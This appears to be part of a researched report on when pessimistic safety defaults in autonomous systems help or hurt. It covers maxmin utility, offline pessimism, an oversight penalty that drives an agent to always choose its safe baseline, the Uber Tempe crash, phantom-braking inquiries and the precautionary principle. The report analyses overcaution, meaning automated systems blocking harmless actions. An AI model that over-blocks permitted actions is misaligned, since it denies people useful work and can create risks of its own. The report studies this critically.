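Another justification is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler formalize this preference in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Their decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions rather than just one, calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution, and ranks the options by their lowest result.

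The uncertain cell's worst-case probability is 4 per cent, which gives a break-even ratio of 24. If the loss from a catastrophe is between 24 and 49 times B, an agent of this kind enters the cell with the known 2 per cent risk but avoids the uncertain one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from assumptions about preferences. One is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options is happy to hedge between them. Suppose only one side of a ridge will hold the rover, and nobody knows which. If the agent picks a side, the worst case is certain failure. A coin toss gives it an even chance of success whichever side is firm, so it prefers the toss.

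Another assumption, certainty-independence, weakens a standard axiom of expected utility. It requires an agent that prefers one option to another to keep that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with a fixed payoff. The standard axiom requires this for mixtures with any third option, including an uncertain one, so it rules out the preference for hedging.

The derivation shows that the worst-case rule is consistent, but not that a designer should want an agent with these preferences. It also doesn't specify which probabilities belong in a machine's set. The same question arises for Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent, whose parameter β determines how many world-models to include. If the set contains a model in which every untried action is disastrous, the agent won't try anything new.

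An alternative to planning for the worst case is to average over the possibilities, which Ni and colleagues call ambiguity-neutral. They prove that when the records are skewed towards one option, the policy that is best on average can outperform the worst-case policy. The size of the advantage depends on how well the records cover good behaviour. The coverage measure for the worst-case policy can grow without limit, while the corresponding measure for averaging stays bounded.

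#### Waiting for evidence

Irreversibility justifies a penalty if the agent can learn more before committing. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 40B. The expected gain from entering either cell now is 0.98B − 0.02 × 40B = 0.18B, so the break-even rule allows both.

Suppose a test would show whether the uncertain cell has no risk or a 4 per cent risk. The rover would enter only if the test showed no risk, which happens half the time, so its expected gain would be 0.5B. It should therefore wait for the test if doing so would reduce that gain by less than 0.32B. The test would not change the estimate for the cell with the known 2 per cent risk, so the rover should enter that cell at once.

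This reason applies specifically to epistemic uncertainty, and it supports only a temporary block. If the rover has no test to run and no further evidence is likely, waiting gains nothing. If accidents are easy to repair, entering the cell may be the best test.

### Why worst-case theory doesn't single out pessimism

Guarantees for pessimistic offline learning may seem to provide a further justification. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined this for an agent that must pick one of several slot machines from fixed records. It scores each machine by

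average reward + a ÷ √(number of plays)

As before, a negative multiplier gives pessimism and a positive one optimism, while zero makes the agent go by the average alone.

Theorists in this area usually judge a rule by its largest expected shortfall on any problem, a standard called minimax. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of agent come close to the best possible result by this standard, provided a isn't too large in either direction. The worst-case shortfall depends mainly on the machine with the fewest plays. If the records hardly cover that machine, a pessimist loses most when it is excellent and an optimist when it is terrible.

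The rules do differ on particular problems. A pessimist needs thorough records of only one good machine, whereas an optimist needs them for every machine worse than some good one, so that it can rule those machines out. Xiao and colleagues argue that the pessimist's condition is easier to meet. They compared bounds on the shortfall when a random subset of machines has unlimited records and the rest have one play each. With 5 of 10 machines well recorded, the pessimist has the better bound in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. With one of two well recorded, the figure is at least 50 per cent. Simulations showed a similar pattern in actual performance, but the comparison assumes that good and bad machines are equally likely to have thorough records.

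Xiao and colleagues also show that no rule can come within a fixed factor of the best achievable result on every problem. Any rule that does very well on one problem does far worse than the best rule on another. This limit doesn't apply to agents that can keep trying actions, at least in the standard long-run theory.

To find a standard that does favour pessimism, Xiao and colleagues divide the shortfall on each problem by how hard it is to predict the best machine's payout, even for someone who knows which machine is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the other two rules can do arbitrarily worse. Under this standard, a rule may lose a lot if the best machine has few records, but only a little if it has many. A designer who worries about missing good but poorly recorded options therefore has little reason to adopt it. Xiao and colleagues themselves describe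 the result as a characterisation of pessimism.

All the average rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so choosing a terrible machine loses no more reward than missing an excellent one. This no longer holds when catastrophes are possible. Suppose a known machine gives a reward of 0.5, and an unknown one gives either 1 or −1,000. Avoiding the unknown machine loses at most 0.5, whereas trying it could leave the agent 1,000.5 worse off. An ordinary worst-case comparison therefore favours pessimism.

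### Why an unlimited loss blocks everything

Some designers may regard a catastrophe as unacceptable whatever the benefit, which makes C infinite. The threshold B ÷ (B + C) then falls to zero, and the agent must block every option with any chance of catastrophe. No finite number of safe trials can show that the chance is exactly zero, so experience alone can never justify allowing an option.

The rule fails if the fallback also carries some risk. A parked rover could still be hit by a rockfall, so standing still has an infinite expected loss too. The agent then can't prefer a one-in-a-billion risk to a one-in-two risk, because both have infinite expected loss.

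A designer could avoid this by telling the agent to minimise the probability of catastrophe and consider reward only to break ties. But exact ties are rare, so the agent would give up any amount of reward for the slightest reduction in risk.

Even a finite penalty can have this effect. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, study an agent that always has a safe baseline action, such as doing nothing. Several evaluators score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's, multiplied by a weight. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus penalty. They prove that above some finite weight, the agent always chooses the baseline. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that for every action other than the baseline, at least one evaluator scores it differently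 from the baseline.

### Setting the strength of caution

Overman and Bayati also show how much weight the agent needs for safety. To keep it from choosing any harmful action, this is enough:

weight = largest advantage of any action over the baseline ÷ smallest danger signal on any harmful action

The danger signal is the total difference in scores before weighting. The better the evaluators separate harmful actions from the baseline, the smaller the weight can be.

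Suppose a rover can always stand still, which is worth 0 points. At some stops it can also drive along a harmful ledge, which looks worth 8 points. At others it can cross a harmless plain, which is worth 5 points and has a danger signal of 0.5. The table shows how the rover's choice at the plain depends on the strength of the ledge's danger signal.

| Signal on the ledge | Weight needed to block the ledge | Score of the plain at that weight | Choice at the plain |
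|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Cross |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | Cross |
| 0.5 | 16 | −3 | Stand still |

A small weight blocks the ledge and hardly affects the plain if the signal on the ledge is strong. But if that signal is no stronger than the one on the plain, a weight that blocks the ledge also blocks the plain. False alarms can therefore occur even when harmful actions are separated from the baseline, unless the signals for harmless actions are weak. The penalty counts any difference from the baseline, so it also applies to actions that the evaluators consider safer than standing still.

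Errors in the evaluators' scores increase the weight needed, because the guarantee subtracts twice the total possible error from the signal. With a signal of 4 and a possible error of 1, the required weight rises from 2 to 4. If the possible error reaches 2, the guarantee no longer gives any safe weight.

Improving the danger signal is thus an alternative to increasing the penalty. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* reaches a related conclusion with a model of how animals evolve to detect and act on cues. There, the best bias depends on the difference between the losses from the two errors, while the best investment in telling cases apart depends on the sum of those losses. If a rover's B and C both increase tenfold, its break-even threshold stays the same, but a sensor that prevents both kinds of error becomes ten times as valuable.

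Overman and Bayati's algorithm raises the weight after harm and lowers it slightly after each harmless action, so designers don't need to know the right weight in advance. The average harm approaches or falls below a chosen target, even if an adversary picks the situations. But the guarantee allows extra harm along the way. If the rover starts with a weight of 0 and adjusts it in steps of up to 0.1, the bound allows about 100 harmful actions beyond the target rate.

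Starting with a high weight reduces this early harm but doesn't prevent later harm. If the target is 1 per cent and the ledge has a signal of 4, the algorithm would take about 8,000 harmless actions to lower the weight from 10 to 2. Soon afterwards, the rover would drive along the next ledge it met. The algorithm detects that the weight is too low only when harm occurs. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend also monitoring individual actions for such risks.

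## When caution is itself dangerous

People usually justify blocking a doubtful action by assuming that the fallback is safe, and that blocking a safe action by mistake does little harm and can be undone. Both assumptions hold fairly well for a robot that can stop and wait. They are less reliable for a car in traffic, and can fail completely for a patient who gets worse without treatment.

### Adding the fallback's risk

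A wheeled rover on flat ground loses only time when it stops. An operator can check the camera images and send it on if the alarm was false. But a two-legged robot falls over if it cuts its motors in mid-stride, and the water tank in the earlier example runs dry if the valve stays closed long enough. Designers therefore have to check the fallback, like any other action, in every state where the system might use it.

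The break-even rule from the previous section treats blocking as harmless. Suppose instead that the fallback has a probability q of causing an accident with loss D. Blocking is then right only when

pC > (1 − p)B + qD

with p, B and C as before. Suppose a car detects something ahead that could be a person or a shadow. Driving on saves a few seconds, worth 1 point, but hitting a person costs 100,000 points. Hard braking is certain to avoid that, but the vehicle behind may run into the car, which costs 10,000 points.

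| Chance that braking causes a rear-end crash | Brake if the chance of a person is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |

With these invented figures, a truck following closely raises the threshold a thousandfold compared with an empty road. At the middle threshold, the car would brake about 1,000 times for each real person. Those stops would cause about ten rear-end crashes, which together would do as much harm as hitting the person.

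The patient's case differs because the fallback can end in the same catastrophe as the action. Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of dying without a drug, and the drug cures the disease but has a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient. D equals C because both losses are a death. If nothing else matters, withholding the drug is right only when p (here 10 per cent) is greater than q (30 per cent). When the fallback was harmless, a larger C pushed the threshold towards zero. Here a larger C raises D equally, so the threshold stays at 30 per cent and higher stakes give no further reason to withhold the drug.

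A pessimistic default could still withhold the drug. Suppose the estimate of the drug's risk has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With k at 2, the judged risk is 34 per cent, which is above the 30 per cent risk of doing nothing. If the estimated risk of doing nothing has a standard deviation of 5 points, the same penalty raises that risk to 40 per cent, and the drug looks better again. Designers should therefore penalise uncertainty about the fallback too.

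Even then, the penalty favours whichever option has more records, and those records can mislead. If doctors withheld the drug mainly from patients who were only mildly ill, withholding it will look safer than it is.

Waiting for more evidence can also be dangerous. If an untreated patient has a 2 per cent chance of dying each day, and a test takes ten days, the patient has about an 18 per cent chance of dying before the result arrives. That is higher than the risk from the drug.

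### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, examined the system's data. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence.

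| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency |
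| 0.2 | An alert sounded, and the system began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Most of the available time had passed before the system detected an emergency. It treated unidentified objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, which is the opposite of a pessimistic default. Each time the system reclassified the woman, it also discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing.

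Uber's concern about false alarms delayed braking in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it did this to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to nonexistent hazards. At 44 mph, a car travels about 20 metres in that second.

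Under a second rule, the system braked if braking within the limits could still avoid a crash. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have made the alert and gradual slowing start earlier, but probably wouldn't have led to hard braking.

By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed from about 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph.

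The main fallback was the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The system did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. The agency calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. Some of the designs in this report also defer to a person, which helps only if that person is paying attention.

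The Volvo's own emergency braking was also switched off, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the crash in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only make an impact less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph and had also changed how the system tracked objects and predicted their paths. The result therefore doesn't show whether Uber could have safely removed the delay from the old system at 45 mph.

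In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Most of the improvement came from recognising her earlier, which gave the car time to stop without an emergency manoeuvre.

### When a car brakes for nothing

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these 25 followed needless braking.

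More direct evidence comes from *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It concerns about 250,000 Daimler trucks that may brake for obstacles that aren't there. Investigators reviewed 347 reports that may relate to the fault. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by 5 mph.

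The document opens a more detailed investigation and does not conclude that the trucks are defective. It reports that trucks of the same models and years with a different braking system, OnGuard, had significantly fewer claims, which suggests that design matters. It gives no figures for how often each system brakes when it should, so we can't tell whether OnGuard also misses more real dangers.

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) opened a similar investigation into 101,066 Volkswagen Atlas cars, describing sudden needless braking as a collision risk.

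NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry into "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas. It counted reports from about 25,900 vehicles but identified no collisions. The complaints concerned cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance software, not emergency braking. Cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override it. After software updates in early 2022, reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard but said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

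The number of false alarms is therefore not a reliable measure of the harm they do. The Tesla inquiry had about 75 times as many reports as the Daimler one but no identified crashes. The inquiries can't explain this difference, because they cover different vehicles and systems and rely on what drivers and manufacturers reported. They also don't compare these crashes with the number that automatic braking prevents, so they don't show that the systems do more harm than good.

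### How false alarms weaken safeguards

False alarms also do harm by leading people to weaken or switch off a safeguard. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of dangers when it is on, but raises so many false alarms that its users keep it switched off 20 per cent of the time. If dangers are equally likely at all times, it catches only about 79 per cent of them. A less sensitive detector that catches 95 per cent and stays on would miss about a quarter as many.

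Uber's one-second delay had a similar effect inside the system. The detector still recognised emergencies, but the car responded to them later, so a test of the detector alone would have shown no change. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing the response may be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected that the delay, together with the rule against braking just to soften a crash, removed protection that other safeguards did not replace.

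Engineers weaken SafeOpt in a similar way when they narrow its error bands to let it explore. Tesla drivers could easily override needless braking, which limited the harm, but a driver who has learned to do this may also override braking that is needed.

Weakening a safeguard is sometimes right. If braking is itself risky, a threshold for braking that ignores this risk is too low, and the designer should raise it. Raising the threshold mostly affects doubtful detections, but a fixed delay slows the response to every detection equally, even when the danger is certain. Designers therefore need to measure how often the whole system misses a danger in everyday use, including any delays and the time it spends switched off.

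### A principle that forbids every option

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar default in public policy, the precautionary principle. Under its weaker forms, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious threat. The 1992 Rio Declaration includes a weak form, limited to cost-effective measures. Stronger forms, which a pessimistic default resembles, require precautions against a possible harm even without proof, and may require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe.

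Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle's strong form gives no guidance, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that rules out any option with a possible harm rules out all of them.

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems usable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, tend to believe that nature is benign, and neglect the side effects of regulation. A designer makes the same mistake by assuming, without checking, that a fallback has no risk. Sunstein accepts that even a low probability of harm may justify regulation, but he wants regulators to consider all the risks, including those that regulation creates.

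The US response to swine flu in 1976 illustrates his point. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how a new strain infected twelve soldiers, one of whom died. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, saying that one ought to "gamble on the side of caution".

One adviser had been wary of injecting 200 million people and had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the programme and a few colleagues rejected this because people might die while the vaccine was being distributed.

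About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme. Hansen and Tickner still think it is far from obvious, even in hindsight, that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, because a real pandemic could have killed millions.

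### How many regulatory alarms are false

Critics of the precautionary principle often claim that it produces many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tested this by collecting 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk didn't exist. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals.

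| Classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm raised but no regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms were the swine flu vaccination, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that regulatory false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precautions.

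However, we can't infer a general rate from these counts, because most of the cases came from a few works by critics of regulation and are not a random sample of precautions. The four are about 5 per cent of the 88, but if all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, the share would rise to 41 per cent. The strict definition also excludes alarms that frightened the public without leading to regulation, such as the claim that a measles vaccine causes autism.

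*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) was an earlier version of the study. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that this version called some risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Such loose criteria could explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

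One-sided feedback may also keep the count of false alarms low. A ban reduces people's exposure to a substance, which limits the evidence that could show the ban was unnecessary, so a false alarm can stay in the "uncertain" group for years. But regulators can sponsor research without lifting a ban, and Hansen and Tickner report that all four false alarms led to a lot of research.

### When the worst case is a reasonable guide

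Some philosophers accept that an unlimited principle of precaution fails and try to define where a limited one applies. Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, adapts conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. On his account, choosing the option with the best worst case is reasonable when all of these hold:

- The people deciding have little reliable information about the probabilities.
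- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The last condition excludes far-fetched disasters, which would otherwise rule out every option. *There is no core to precaution* replies that no single rule can capture precaution, and that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

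Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) instead requires precautions to be proportional to how plausible and severe the threat is. Proportionality requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the precaution with the smallest downsides among those that pass this test.

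Suppose driving on has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious crash and hard braking has a 1 in 500 chance. A rule against any risk above 1 in 1,000 forbids both, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. A rule against risks above 1 in 200 forbids only driving on, so it can recommend braking without also forbidding it. If slowing gently would also bring the risk below 1 in 200 and disrupt traffic less, it is the better choice on grounds of efficiency. Proportionality answers Sunstein's objection, but applying it requires at least a rough idea of the risk of each action.

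Whether a pessimistic design meets Gardiner's conditions depends largely on where it is used. Applied to the earlier examples, they give roughly these results.

| Design and use | Are the odds largely unknown? | Is the guaranteed result good enough? | Is the worst case realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, tuning a machine that already works well | Yes, at untried settings | Yes, the known safe setting | If the cap on how fast safety changes is sensible |
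| Strict shield on the water tank | Yes, if nobody has measured the flows | Yes, if the tank only has to stay between its limits | If the assumed inflow is possible |
| Cohen and Hutter's agent with a competent mentor | Partly, since it assigns probabilities to its models | In the long run, if matching the mentor is enough | Less so as β approaches 1 |
| CQL with plentiful records of a rare, good action | No | No, it may give up a large known gain | Not for that action, whose value the records show |
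| Emergency braking in dense traffic | No, tests and road data can provide estimates | No, braking can cause a crash | Yes |

The remaining condition, that other options could be unacceptable, holds in the first two rows if a failure would wreck the equipment or hurt someone. It doesn't hold for CQL when the worst result is only a low reward. Probabilistic shields with reliable probabilities don't meet the first condition, but that doesn't matter because they can compare risks directly. A robust shield fits Gardiner's conditions best when it has little data, and the case for using the worst value weakens as its intervals narrow.

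*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for worst-case reasoning than aversion to ambiguity, or unknown odds. On that view, an emergency braking system could give extra weight to the worst outcomes even when the odds are well measured, but it would also have to count the worst outcomes of braking.

The worst result is death whether or not the patient gets the drug, so the worst case alone can't settle the choice. Only the probabilities of death, 10 per cent with the drug and 30 per cent without it, give a reason to prefer giving it.
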